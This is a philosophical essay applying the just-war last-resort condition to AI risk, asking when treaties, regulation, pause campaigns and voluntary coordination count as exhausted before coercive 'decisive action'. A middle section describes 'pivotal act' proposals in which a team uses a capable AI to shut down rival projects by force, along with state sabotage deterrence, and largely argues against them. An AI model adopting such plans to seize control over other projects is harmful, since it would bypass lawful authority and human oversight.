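# When Cooperative Routes to AI Safety Count as Exhausted

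## The last-resort condition and the four cooperative routes

The last-resort condition permits a person or a government to use harmful or unlawful means against a danger only if no acceptable less harmful way of averting it remains. The condition comes from just war theory, the branch of ethics concerned with when going to war is permissible, but people appeal to it whenever someone proposes to do one wrong to prevent a worse one. It entered the debate about artificial intelligence in the 2020s.

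Some researchers and campaigners fear that AI companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and that nobody will be able to control it. Most of them hope to prevent this through agreement or law. Some go further and argue that if these fail, it is permissible to stop the dangerous projects without general consent. That argument needs a definition of failure. A negotiation can stall for years and then produce a treaty, and a bill that fails in one session often returns in the next, so someone who says "we have tried everything" may only be impatient.

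### Last resort among the conditions for a just war

Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions that just war theorists traditionally place on going to war. The war must have a just cause, meaning that it attempts to avert the right kind of injury. Whoever fights it must have the authority to do so, and must intend to achieve the just cause rather than use it as an excuse. The war must have a reasonable prospect of success and be proportionate, with the good it achieves outweighing the harm it does. It must also be a last resort, meaning that no less harmful way of achieving the just cause exists.

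Proportionality and last resort are easy to confuse because both weigh harms against goods. We judge proportionality by comparing the act with letting the threat take its course, and last resort by comparing it with every other option that might avert or reduce the threat. Suppose an attacker is about to kill someone. Killing the attacker would be proportionate, but if the victim could stop the attack by knocking the attacker out, killing would be unnecessary and therefore wrong. Both comparisons have to use expected harms, weighting each possible harm by its probability, because outcomes are uncertain.

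Lazar warns against treating the six conditions as a checklist. On this view, only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, and the others matter because they help determine whether those two are met. A war with a poor chance of success is usually disproportionate, since it does great harm for little likely gain, but it can still be the least awful option.

*Just-War Theories*, by Childress, gives a reason to apply the last-resort condition to protesters and saboteurs as well as to armies. The argument starts from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which always carries moral weight but which a stronger duty can override. Not injuring or killing others is such a duty. Anyone who wants to override it bears a heavy burden of proof, and cannot meet that burden if some other course would achieve the same aim without the injury. This reasoning applies to any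 act that sacrifices one duty to another, which is why similar conditions appear in discussions of civil disobedience, boycotts and revolution. Dietrich Bonhoeffer, the German theologian whom the Nazi regime put to death for involvement in the 1944 plot against Hitler, held that killing a tyrant must be a last resort, and that people low in the political hierarchy, or outside it, should act only after others have failed.

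Childress says the last-resort condition does not require anyone to attempt measures that offer no reasonable expectation of success. In *The Last of Last Resort*, Aloyo (2014) includes the same limit in the version of the condition he considers most plausible, which permits force only after one has exhausted every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of achieving the just cause. Few just war theorists dispute the condition, but Suzanne Uniacke argues in *The Condition of Last Resort* that whether it is defensible depends on how one interprets it, and writers have interpreted "last" in several competing ways.

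### Supreme emergency

Arguments about catastrophe often borrow from a more extreme doctrine, that of "supreme emergency." Michael Walzer (1977) takes the phrase from Winston Churchill and asks, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, whether any danger could permit a government to kill innocent people deliberately. He reluctantly answers yes, but only if the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He contrasts this standard with the "back-to-the-wall" argument that anything goes once conventional means are hopeless or worn out. He observes that every losing side has its back to the wall, and that it matters a great deal whether defeat would mean paying an indemnity or being massacred.

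Walzer's main case is the British bombing of German cities, which killed some 300,000 people, most of them civilians. Between the fall of France in 1940 and the summer of 1942, a Nazi victory looked close, and Britain had no other offensive weapon. Walzer thinks the bombing was defensible in those two years, as a wager of a certain crime against an immeasurable evil. But he thinks it stops being defensible if there is "even a reasonable chance of another way". In July 1942 Churchill said that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other possibilities. The bombing continued, and the great majority of its victims died after the emergency had passed.

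The same book gives an example of the opposite error. At the beginning of 1940, before the Allied armies had fought a battle, Churchill was already calling the situation a supreme emergency while pressing for Britain to mine the waters of neutral Norway. Walzer describes this as overriding the rules at the first minute rather than the last.

Most of the drastic steps people discuss for AI fall well short of killing the innocent and do not need so strong a permission, but Walzer's two tests still apply. The danger must be both serious and close. A superintelligence that might kill everyone would clearly be serious enough, even by the stricter wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* quotes from Walzer's later work, which requires nothing less than "communal death". Whether the danger is close is much more contested, and on Walzer's account it must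 be close no matter how serious it is.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the AI safety term "pivotal act" dates to a 2015 article on Arbital, an online reference site, and caught on after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a superintelligence research group, released a set of conversations in 2021. Most people seem to have picked the term up from context without reading the definition. It covers actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later, and in current use it means an event that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improves the odds.

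That definition doesn't require coercion. One standard example is an AI that runs human researchers as very fast simulations, so that they gain centuries of working time on the safety problem. In the most debated version, though, the first team to build a safe and very capable AI uses it to shut down all other projects by force.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected that merely intending to carry out that plan does damage. He expected rival developers who learn of the intention to fear for their property and perhaps their safety, and to race harder, while the team itself fills up with people who distrust everyone outside it. Critch also argued that even if one unsafe project could destroy the world, the team with the safe AI need not be the one to stop it. The team could instead show outsiders what its systems can do and help governments to regulate. Critch therefore contrasts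 a pivotal act, which a single agent carries out, with a pivotal process, in which many states and institutions each do part of the work of moving humanity onto a safer path.

Defenders of pivotal acts replied that such processes seem gentle only when described vaguely, because someone would still have to enforce the result on countries that refused it. They also argued that if there is even a modest chance that humanity will need a pivotal act, making the subject shameful to discuss leaves everyone unprepared. The reply has some force against Critch's confidence in distributed solutions, but it does not answer the point about intentions, which bears directly on the last-resort condition. An actor whose preparations frighten others out of cooperating has helped to close the cooperative routes, and is badly placed to use their closure as an excuse.

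### Cooperative routes and decisive action

A cooperative route, then, is a way of reducing AI risk that works through agreement or lawful authority. Four kinds matter here.

- Treaties bind states to one another. An example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft that no state has adopted.
- Regulation binds companies and traders through national law, as when a government controls the export of advanced AI chips.
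- Pause campaigns try to move public opinion and, through it, companies and governments. The best known is the open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months.
- Voluntary coordination consists of promises that developers make without legal compulsion, such as the safety commitments that sixteen companies made around the Seoul summit in May 2024.

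The four routes overlap. A pause campaign succeeds only when a company or a legislature acts on it, so its success always depends on one of the other routes.

Decisive action is a coercive or unlawful step meant to stop an AI project without its developers' consent. A regulator who closes a project under a statute also acts without their consent, but has lawful authority to do so, so this counts as a cooperative route. Decisive action ranges in severity from protesters blocking the entrance to a company's offices and accepting arrest to a state using force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a world in which rival powers deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, from covert interference to physical attack. It notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that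 Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

These authors present the threat of sabotage as a constant feature of great-power rivalry and do not reserve it for when diplomacy has run out. Under the notes to the draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, military action against a state that is building superintelligence should come only after all other diplomacy has failed, and should stop once the threat is gone. Such force falls on the border between cooperation and coercion, since it would coerce a state in the name of an agreement. It is uncertain whether governments would go that far. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason for doubt, arguing that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction.

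### The argument

The reasoning that leads from AI risk to decisive action has a simple form.

1. The danger is catastrophic.
2. Decisive action could avert it.
3. Every cooperative route is exhausted.
4. So decisive action is permissible.

What follows is about premise 3, which deserves separate treatment for two reasons. People who agree about the danger disagree sharply about this premise, and it is a claim about treaties, legislatures and companies, so there is a record to examine.

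Even if premise 3 were true, the conclusion would not follow. The argument leaves out proportionality. An attack that started a war between nuclear powers might do more expected harm than the project it stopped, even if diplomacy were hopeless. The argument also leaves out authority. Even if some actor could permissibly act, it would not follow that a particular activist group or company could. Finally, premise 2 is only that decisive action could work, which is much weaker than a reasonable prospect of success.

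Premise 3 is not enough to meet the last-resort condition, because there are milder kinds of force between talk and the gravest kinds. Walzer makes this point about Iraq in a 2006 preface. The embargo, inspections and no-fly zones all involved force or the threat of it, but they were far less harmful than an invasion and had already prevented Iraq from developing weapons of mass destruction. Someone who had rightly given up on persuading Saddam Hussein would still not have reached the last resort in 2003.

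The list of alternatives also depends on which danger premise 1 refers to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how a state that leads in AI could convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to dominate them, which might be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war. Such reassurance is an alternative to attack if the danger is domination by a rival, but it would do nothing against a superintelligence that nobody can control.

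### Failed, futile, stalled and exhausted

The meaning of premise 3 depends on four terms, all defined relative to the window, the period during which an action could still avert the danger. A route has failed if people seriously tried it without averting the danger and it has no reasonable prospect of doing so in the time left. A route is futile if it has no reasonable prospect of success in the time left, whether or not anyone has tried it. A route has stalled if it is making no progress now but could still succeed in the time left. The cooperative routes are exhausted when every one of them has failed or is futile.

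A leaking ceiling illustrates the difference between failed, futile, stalled and exhausted routes. Water from the flat above will bring down a tenant's ceiling in about an hour. The owner of that flat is away, and the tenant is thinking of breaking the upstairs door. The tenant has rung the owner six times and then learned from a relative that the owner is on a plane until midnight, so that route has failed. The letting agency has a key but does not open until Monday, so asking it is futile, and the tenant need not leave a message for form's sake. The caretaker also has a key and set out a while ago, but is stuck in traffic a mile away. That route has only stalled, because the caretaker could still arrive in time. The routes are therefore not exhausted, and the tenant should not break the door. If the caretaker then rings to say that the police have closed the road until evening, that route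 has failed too, and the routes are exhausted. Even then, breaking the door would not be a last resort if the tenant could stop the water by turning a valve in the basement, without permission but without damage.

The example also shows that whether a cooperative route has failed depends on how much time is left. If the ceiling would hold until tomorrow, waiting for the owner to return at midnight would be a good solution. Similarly, the same silence in a negotiation can be a stall if the danger is ten years away and a failure if it is six months away, so two people who agree on every fact about the talks may still disagree about whether the talks have failed.

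By these definitions every failed route is also futile, but a failed route has been tried, so there is evidence of what happened. The case for calling an untried route futile rests only on a prediction, and predictions that other people will refuse to cooperate are easy to make and hard to check. A claim of exhaustion that rests mainly on untried routes is therefore weaker than one that rests on a record of serious attempts, even though both satisfy the definition.

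Judging the routes one at a time can also understate their combined chance of success. If each of the four had a one-in-ten chance of averting the danger, someone who considered one in ten too low to be a reasonable prospect would judge them all futile. But if their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about one in three, which few people would call hopeless. The chances are surely not independent, since the same rivalry between states or the same public indifference could block all four, so the true figure would be lower. Still, anyone who declares the routes exhausted has to estimate what they could achieve in combination, which can't be done just by judging each one futile separately.

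## What "last" requires: four readings

Read literally, "last" suggests that an actor must try every milder option before using force. Among the more careful defenders of the last-resort condition, some require only a reasonable attempt at the options that had a chance of working. Others require a comparison of the harm that each available option would do, regardless of order. One critic, Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, would drop the condition altogether. These differences matter most for a cooperative route that nobody has tried, because it rules out force on the literal reading but may not on the others.

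### Trying everything

The literal reading, which Aloyo calls "strict last resort", forbids war until the actor has tried every alternative, including diplomacy, threats and sanctions. War foreseeably kills innocent people, so we seem to owe it to them to first try anything else that might work. Another advantage is practical, since nobody can satisfy this reading just by predicting that diplomacy would fail.

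Walzer objects that nobody can satisfy the literal reading. In a passage that Aloyo quotes, he says that we can never reach "lastness", or can never know that we have reached it, because there is always something else to do. A government can send another envoy or give the sanctions another month. Taken literally, then, the condition would forbid every war, including wars that meet all the other conditions for being just. Aloyo considers whether a government could meet the condition by opening talks, freezing a few officials' assets and imposing a full embargo in a single day, and rightly rejects this because most measures take time to work. But giving each measure a reasonable time to work means abandoning the literal reading.

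Aloyo argues that sanctions alone were unlikely to end the Syrian civil war or the Assad government's atrocities in the short or medium term, but that a literal reading of last resort would have required other states to impose them before using force. Those states would have lost time in which they might have saved lives.

Walzer is nonetheless severe with people who claim to have run out of options. In "Terrorism: A Critique of Excuses", and again after the September 11 attacks in *Excusing Terror* (The American Prospect, 2001), he considers this excuse for terrorism and answers that one has to try many things, more than once. A movement can't organise a single demonstration, fail to win at once, and declare that it may now turn to murder. "Politics is an art of repetition," and activists learn by doing the same thing over and over. He thinks that most terrorists favoured terror from the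 beginning. Walzer also challenges officials who say that they had no choice but to bomb villages, asking what exactly they tried first.

Walzer can consistently say that nobody can run out of options and also blame people for not having run out, because his second argument answers an excuse. People who say "we have tried everything" are claiming to satisfy the literal reading, so Walzer asks them to list what they tried. He doesn't suggest that a long enough list would permit terrorism, since he thinks that people with no alternative but to murder bystanders should do nothing.

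The point about repetition also applies to milder acts, as does a remark about weakness. Walzer observes in The American Prospect that terrorist groups often lack alternatives because they have failed to mobilise their own people. A peaceful campaign can have a similar problem. If few people come to its marches, the organisers have learned that they haven't persuaded the public yet, not that nobody could.

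### A reasonable attempt

Childress avoids Walzer's objection by excusing an actor from measures that offer no reasonable expectation of success. He also connects last resort with the old practice of declaring war. An ultimatum is a final attempt at persuasion, and a government that goes to war without announcing its intention and reasons has failed to explain itself to its citizens, the enemy, and third parties who must decide how to respond. An actor who never said what would make it hold back would therefore have skipped one of the easiest attempts available.

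"Reasonable expectation" is vague, and the philosopher Lango (2014), in *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, tries to make it precise enough to use. Courts apply phrases such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", so he thinks we need not despair of knowing when we have reached the last resort. His principle forbids pursuing a goal by military action if it is reasonable to attempt it by nonmilitary means. He presumes that some nonmilitary measure is reasonable, and whoever wants to use force has to rebut that presumption. They must describe each alternative in sufficient detail and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would not achieve the goal, that its grievous harms would outweigh its benefits, or that it would be substantially more awful than the military action.

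The demand for detail is stricter than it looks. Nobody could prove that "diplomacy" in general is hopeless, but one might be able to prove it of a negotiation between named states, on particular terms, by a certain date. The demand for proof is also strict, because if talks had a thirty per cent chance of success, nobody could show by clear and convincing evidence that they "would not achieve the goal". Childress, who asks only whether success is a reasonable expectation, might let an actor skip such talks. Lango adds that rebutting the presumption doesn't make force permissible, since it removes only one of the prohibitions.

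Lango also counts civil disobedience, and even threats of force, among the measures to try before using force. Negotiation and mediation need the other side's consent, but protest does not, so an opponent's refusal to talk does not rule it out.

To test the principle, Lango imagines how members of the UN Security Council might have argued about Darfur, in western Sudan, at different dates. In March 2004, when thousands had already died, those who favour intervention and those who favour talks agree that there is a just cause for intervening. But they also agree that they have no clear evidence that negotiations would fail, so negotiation comes first. A limited ceasefire agreement followed the next month. By April 2005, however, the talks had been stalled since December, and possibly 10,000 or more people were dying each month. Lango's interventionists still can't prove that talks would fail.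 They argue instead that continuing with talks alone would be substantially more awful than a limited intervention, and the two sides compromise on a no-fly zone while negotiations continue. By July 2011 the fighting was only sporadic, and both sides agree that negotiation and mediation must come before any no-fly zone.

The imagined quarrel of 2005 is about a stalled route. The interventionists don't say the route is futile, but they would still use force because people would die during the wait. They are comparing harms, which goes well beyond asking whether anyone has made a reasonable attempt.

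### Rawls on civil disobedience

John Rawls applies a similar standard to much milder acts. The part of *A Theory of Justice* reproduced as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* concerns public, nonviolent lawbreaking that aims to change a law or policy in a nearly just democracy. Before breaking the law, protesters should have made the normal appeals to the majority in good faith, and those appeals should have failed. For example, the political parties may have shown no interest, attempts at repeal may have failed, and legal demonstrations may have had no effect. Rawls calls civil disobedience a last resort, but notes that he does not require protesters to exhaust the legal means, since people can always repeat an appeal and "free speech is always possible". If past attempts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic", protesters may reasonably think that further attempts would be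 fruitless.

Even this may be too strict. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the possibility that there is always another lawful avenue, such as appealing to a new administration, and quote Martin Luther King's complaint that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never". Rawls largely answers this worry, since his condition doesn't require protesters to try every avenue. The condition is also only a presumption. If a legislature banned the religion of a weak minority, Rawls would not expect the minority to begin with normal political procedures.

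One can always ask again after a refusal. Walzer thinks this repetition is how politics works, while Rawls thinks it is pointless after enough refusals. Much of the difference comes from the acts they have in mind. Rawls's protesters break the law to make one more appeal to the majority. They act openly, avoid violence and accept their punishment. It seems fair to require fewer failed attempts before such an act than before one that kills.

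But it would be a mistake to apply this permission directly to protests against AI projects. Rawls would mostly limit civil disobedience to clear violations of basic liberties and equal opportunity. He would leave questions that depend on speculative theory and extensive statistics, as most economic policy does, to the political process, partly because protesters can't easily convince others of their good faith. The danger from superintelligence is far graver than a bad tax law, but the evidence for it looks more like the evidence in an economic dispute than like proof that people have been denied the vote. Rawls also notes that if one minority may break the law once its appeals have failed, so may every other minority in a similar position, and that if they all did so at once, they could damage the constitution they rely on.

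### Comparing harms

Walzer also writes, in a sentence Aloyo quotes, that measures short of war are preferable whenever they offer "similar or nearly similar effectiveness". This standard compares options by how much harm they do and how likely they are to work, regardless of what anyone has already tried. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, tries to say exactly how we should make the comparison.

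Lazar begins with the idea that a defensive harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker, and then revises it in two ways. The harm should be "morally weighted", so that harm to bystanders also counts, and counts for more than harm to the attacker. We should also judge the defender by the evidence that a reasonable person in that position would have. If a hidden button under the defender's desk would have raised a barrier, but the defender had no way of knowing about it, shooting the attacker could still have been necessary. Otherwise lethal defence would almost never be justified, because there is nearly always some less harmful option that the defender doesn't know how to use. This also somewhat weakens Walzer's objection, since an alternative that nobody could reasonably have thought of doesn't count.

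The harder problem is that options differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose the defender can disarm the attacker, breaking a rib, with a 0.5 chance of success, or shoot the attacker dead with a 0.9 chance. The simple idea tells the defender to disarm, and would give the same advice if the chance were only 0.1. We could instead let the defender take the likeliest option that is proportionate. But then the defender could kill even if disarming had a 0.85 chance, for a gain of only 0.05. Nor does it help to look for a less harmful option with a "similar" chance, because wherever we draw the line of similarity, the same trouble reappears on either side of it. Lazar concludes that we have to trade harm off against chances of success. If option 1 is more harmful than option 2, it is necessary only if

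I₁ − I₂ ≤ A₁ − A₂

where I is the harm that an option inflicts and A is the harm that it averts, both weighted morally and by probability.

In an invented example, the defender's death counts as 100 units of harm, the attacker's death as 30, because the attacker is to blame, and the broken rib as 1. Shooting averts an expected 90 units and disarming averts 50. Shooting is necessary because it averts 40 more units than disarming and inflicts only 29 more. If disarming had a 0.85 chance of success, shooting would avert only 5 more units, less than the extra 29 it inflicts, and would be unnecessary.

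On this reading, "last" refers to an option's place in order of harm, not time. Past attempts still matter, but only as evidence of what would work.

Lazar adds that the test becomes harder to pass as we become less sure that the threat is real and unjustified, or that the people we would harm have forfeited any of their protection. Enough uncertainty could rule out force altogether, leaving only surrender or nonviolent means, even ones very unlikely to succeed. Since informed people disagree so much about the danger from superintelligence, this is a serious obstacle to decisive action. It is easy to miss if we ask only about attempts, because we can be right that talks are futile but wrong about the danger they concern.

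Some options exist only if other people join in. Lazar imagines three people who each face a different attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Only the group can choose to act together, since each person can merely propose it to the others. Judged as a group, then, they would kill unnecessarily if they each acted alone. A treaty is this kind of option, because a state can propose one but can't create it without the others.

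### The case for dropping the condition

Aloyo's argument for abolition runs roughly as follows.

1. When we choose between policies that could achieve a just cause, what matters is how many innocent people they harm and how badly, and not whether they are violent.
2. Peaceful policies sometimes harm more innocent people than force would.
3. Most versions of last resort require the peaceful policy even then.
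4. The remaining version, which compares harms, only repeats what proportionality already requires.
5. So we should drop last resort and rely on proportionality.

The main evidence for premise 2 comes from economic sanctions. Sanctions against Iraq in the 1990s may have killed a great many people, including many children, although Aloyo acknowledges that the estimates are disputed. He also cites a study by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, which found that major sanctions had more than twice the effect of major military conflicts on healthy life expectancy. One real case is enough to establish the premise, and there very probably is one. But these sanctions were broad and impoverished whole populations, and it is hard to think of anything comparable among AI treaties, company commitments or pause campaigns. A long pause might delay medical advances that would save lives, but stopping the projects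 by force would delay them too.

For negotiation, Aloyo relies on the harm that talks would allow. Suppose that soon after the Rwandan genocide began, talks had a reasonable chance of ending it within two weeks. Suppose also that an armed intervention would have killed half as many people as the killers would murder in that time, and that most of its victims would have been killers themselves. Insisting on talks first would have been monstrous. The example is convincing, but it depends heavily on premise 1, because it counts people we fail to save alongside people we kill. Someone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save could agree with Aloyo about Rwanda, where the numbers are so lopsided, and disagree in closer cases.

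Premise 3 is the weakest step, because it is largely untrue of the better versions of last resort. It is true of the literal reading, and of any reasonable-attempt reading based only on chances of success. It is doubtful for Childress, who asks whether another course would let us avoid sacrificing the duty not to injure people, since sanctions that kill children sacrifice that duty. It is false of Lazar's test, which compares the harms and so would rule out the deadlier sanctions at once. By contrast, the version that Aloyo discusses as "necessity last resort" forbids war whenever peaceful means could work, however deadly they are.

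That leaves premise 4, where Aloyo is largely right. He adopts Thomas Hurka's account of proportionality, which requires that the expected benefits outweigh the expected costs and that, among the options that pass this test, we choose the one with the lowest costs. The second requirement is very close to the comparative reading of last resort, so Aloyo mostly keeps that condition while no longer listing it separately. One could also argue that proportionality is the redundant condition. On Lazar's analysis, a defender must compare each harmful option with every alternative, usually including doing no harm, so whatever passes the necessity test is normally proportionate as well. Lazar keeps both conditions because in unusual cases every option is disproportionate, as when a defender who faces a broken wrist can only choose between killing the attacker and putting the attacker in hospital for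 a year.

Aloyo prefers to speak of proportionality, partly because "last resort" has so many meanings that it invites mistakes. That is hard to deny, but the change would also remove Lango's presumption in favour of peaceful means, and with it the demand for proof that they would not work. Some people defend last resort by arguing that war is too unpredictable to enter any earlier. Aloyo replies that a careful probability estimate already includes unpredictable harms. That is true, but an actor who is keen to strike may not make a careful estimate, and other people can check a record of sincere attempts more easily than a forecast.

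### A treaty proposed but never negotiated

Suppose researchers have published a draft treaty to halt work on superintelligence. Some governments have spoken well of it, but none has formally proposed it to the others, and no talks have begun. Every other cooperative route has failed or is futile. Someone is considering decisive action and says the treaty is hopeless.

In this invented example, the catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm. The treaty has a 0.2 chance of preventing it and causes no harm itself, so it averts an expected 20 units. The action has a 0.5 chance, so it averts an expected 50, but it also inflicts harm on innocent people, which could be 20 units or 40. In the table, "allowed" means only that the reading in question does not rule the action out.

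| Reading | Action inflicts 20 units | Action inflicts 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Reasonable attempt | Forbidden, unless 0.2 is too low to be a reasonable chance | Forbidden, unless 0.2 is too low to be a reasonable chance |
| Comparative | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Abolition | Allowed | Forbidden, unless 0.2 is too low to be a reasonable chance |

A treaty that nobody has negotiated can't have failed, so on the reasonable-attempt reading the actor has to show that negotiating it would be futile. Lango would require clear and convincing evidence about a negotiation between particular states on particular terms, and the silence of governments that nobody has formally asked doesn't meet that standard. Publishing a draft doesn't meet Rawls's standard either, because it is not yet an appeal to the governments that would have to sign the treaty. The amount of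 harm the action would do matters here only if the actor invokes Lango's awfulness standard.

On the comparative reading, the action is justified if it inflicts 20 units but not if it inflicts 40, because it averts only 30 more than the treaty. Aloyo's rule usually gives the same answer, but it also requires a permissible policy to have a reasonable chance of success. If the treaty's 0.2 chance is too low, the rule excludes it from the comparison. The only alternative left is to do nothing, so an action that inflicts 40 units to avert 50 passes. Lazar has no such threshold, so the treaty stays in the comparison and the action fails. In this case, dropping the last-resort condition would make force easier to justify.

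However, the comparative verdict is sensitive to the estimated probabilities. If the treaty's chance were 0.35, the action would avert only 15 units more, and inflicting even 20 would be too much. The same is true if the catastrophe has only an even chance of occurring, since that halves both figures for harm averted. Nobody has good grounds for choosing between 0.2 and 0.35 when no government has received a formal proposal. Making one would take little effort, and the replies would be better evidence than speculation. So although past attempts do not matter in themselves on the comparative reading, it still gives the actor a strong practical reason to propose the treaty first, unless the delay would make it too late to act.

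The answer also depends on who is acting. A small country could say that the treaty is not one of its options, because the leading AI powers would have to join. That is correct by Lazar's individual standard, but the country could still propose the treaty and press for it, and it would have to compare decisive action with that option. The leading powers can't make the same excuse, because together they could create the treaty by agreeing to it. If one of them attacked another's project before either had offered terms, they would, as a group, have caused harm they could have avoided.

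## Telling a failed negotiation from a stalled one

A negotiation is stalled rather than failed if it could still succeed in the time left. From outside, the two can look the same, with delegates repeating old speeches, meetings ending without a date for the next one, and each side blaming the other. International judges have to tell them apart because many treaties let one state sue another only after trying to negotiate, and the judges have worked out fairly clearly what counts as trying. Research on negotiation is more useful for understanding what restarts stalled talks.

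### Georgia v. Russia

On 12 August 2008, five days after war broke out over the breakaway Georgian region of South Ossetia, Georgia sued Russia at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. It accused Russia of ethnic cleansing in breach of the convention against racial discrimination. The convention lets a state bring to the Court any dispute "which is not settled by negotiation" or by the convention's own procedures. Georgia argued that this requires only that the dispute be unsettled. The International Court of Justice (2011) held that a state must try to settle the dispute before it sues. Under Georgia's reading the phrase would add nothing, because a settled dispute is no longer a dispute.

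A state that wants to sue another must at least make "a genuine attempt" to engage the other in discussions aimed at resolving the dispute. Accusations and rebuttals do not count, and the discussions must concern the same matter as the lawsuit. The state must then pursue the talks as far as possible, and may sue only when they have failed or become futile or deadlocked. Whether they have is a question of fact in each case.

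Georgia did not meet the first requirement, a genuine attempt to negotiate. The Court found no dispute about racial discrimination before 9 August, so it looked for an attempt between then and 12 August. Years of earlier talks about South Ossetia's status and Russia's peacekeepers did not count, because they concerned other matters. On 9 August Georgia's president told foreign journalists that Russian troops had committed ethnic cleansing, and the next day its representative told the UN Security Council that the extermination of the Georgian population was under way. The Court treated these statements as evidence of a dispute and not as offers to discuss it. Georgia also relied on a press conference at which Russia's foreign minister said he did not think Russia would be in a mood even to speak with the Georgian president. The Court held that this could not have ended talks on racial discrimination,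 since nobody had genuinely attempted any. It found by ten votes to six that it had no jurisdiction.

Five of the six judges in the minority called this approach formalistic in their *Joint Dissenting Opinion* (Owada, Simma and colleagues, 2011). They would have asked only whether there was still a reasonable prospect of settling the dispute by negotiation, and they thought it unrealistic to see even the slightest chance of that in August 2008. They argued that a formal offer to negotiate would be pointless when one state accuses another of ethnic cleansing and the other flatly denies it. They cited a 1962 case about South West Africa, now Namibia, in which the Court considered how likely further talks were to succeed and saw no reason to expect a settlement while both sides remained "adamant".

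The majority required a record of failed negotiations, while the dissenters would have accepted proof that negotiating was futile. The dissenters' test was better, since a cooperative route can be exhausted in either way, but their evidence was weak. Nobody had asked Russia to discuss the matter, and its foreign minister, although furious with Georgia's president, had not ruled out other talks. The majority's stricter test also did Georgia relatively little harm. According to Civil.ge, a Georgian news site, the government said that the Court might still hear the case once formal negotiations were exhausted. An actor who has taken decisive action can't go back and negotiate first, so it would be odd to demand less of that actor than of a state that only wants a hearing, unless trying to negotiate would use up the time left to act.

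The same rule gave the opposite result in 2024. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 12 November 2024* (2024) describes a case Armenia brought against Azerbaijan under the same convention. Armenia had written to Azerbaijan in November 2020, alleging breaches of particular provisions. Azerbaijan rejected the claims but said it remained open to negotiating. They spent months agreeing on procedure, then held four in-person meetings between July and September 2021 but made no progress. Armenia sued the day after the last meeting. Azerbaijan objected that the talks had only just begun and pointed to proposals it had made in August, but the judges found that these were for joint actions that could not have resolved the dispute. Neither side's position had changed substantially since the first letters, so the judges saw "no realistic possibility" of a settlement and dismissed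 the objection by sixteen votes to one.

Armenia succeeded in showing that negotiations had failed after about ten months of talks, and the Court said that the number and length of the exchanges do not decide the matter. Azerbaijan's willingness to keep talking did not decide it either, because Azerbaijan had offered nothing that addressed the disagreement. Still, ten months without progress is only modest evidence that a government will never change its position. It may be enough to let a lawsuit proceed, but it is far too little to justify an irreversible action.

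### Unlikely and futile

A similar rule applies when a foreign government injures a private person, who must normally seek redress in that country's courts before their own government can take up the claim. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, listed exceptions to this rule in Article 15 of its draft articles on diplomatic protection. One covers courts that offer "no reasonable possibility" of effective redress. The Commission had considered two other tests, but thought "obviously futile" would be too hard for the injured person to meet and "no reasonable prospect of success" too easy.

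The Commission explained the difference between a reasonable prospect and a reasonable possibility. The injured person has to show that the system can't reasonably be expected to provide relief, for example because the courts have no jurisdiction, the judges notoriously lack independence, or a consistent line of precedents goes against such claims. It is not enough to show that the chances are low, or that another appeal would be difficult or expensive.

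A cooperative route is futile if it has no reasonable prospect of success in the time left. This definition is close to the wording that the Commission found too generous, so anyone applying it should be careful not to treat an unlikely route as futile. They should be able to explain why the route can't work, beyond the fact that it hasn't worked yet. The comparison with courts is imperfect, because judges usually follow their precedents, while a government can reverse its policy in a week. A series of refusals is therefore weaker evidence of futility in diplomacy than in law.

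The Commission also excused the injured person if the state that allegedly caused the injury unduly delayed the proceedings. A similar rule seems right for negotiations, since a government that stalls the talks has weak grounds to complain that others gave up early.

Article 42 of the United Nations Charter applies the same distinction to the use of force. The Security Council may take military action if it considers that measures such as sanctions "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The first half of that phrase describes futility and the second describes failure, so the Council doesn't have to try sanctions before it turns to force. The Charter sets no test of inadequacy, but it leaves the judgment to fifteen states, five of which can veto a decision. A single government or campaign group that predicts that peaceful measures "would be inadequate" is claiming the same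 freedom without having to persuade anyone else.

### When stalled talks revive

In *Ripeness*, the political scientist Zartman (2000) argues that negotiations depend heavily on timing as well as on the terms on offer. On this theory, a conflict is ripe for serious talks when both sides believe that they are in a painful stalemate they can't escape by escalating, that a negotiated solution is possible, and that the other side is also willing to look for one. They often then take up proposals that have been around for years. A catastrophe that is approaching, or that they have just avoided, makes ripeness more likely because it shows how much worse things could get.

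The deciding factor is what the parties perceive. White and black leaders in South Africa began to negotiate in 1990 because they saw a catastrophe coming, not because of the casualties they were already suffering. Elsewhere in southern Africa, the American diplomat Chester Crocker spent years mediating the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola and South African troops from Namibia. The talks became productive only after heavy fighting in 1987 and 1988 ended in a draw.

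Stalled talks should revive when a side stops expecting to win, or when leaders start saying they could make a deal with the other side. Zartman's *Negotiation and Conflict Management* (2007) adds that the stalemate must stay painful once talks begin, and that the parties must turn the way out into a formula that attracts them both. Ripeness is necessary for serious talks, but it does not guarantee that they will begin or succeed.

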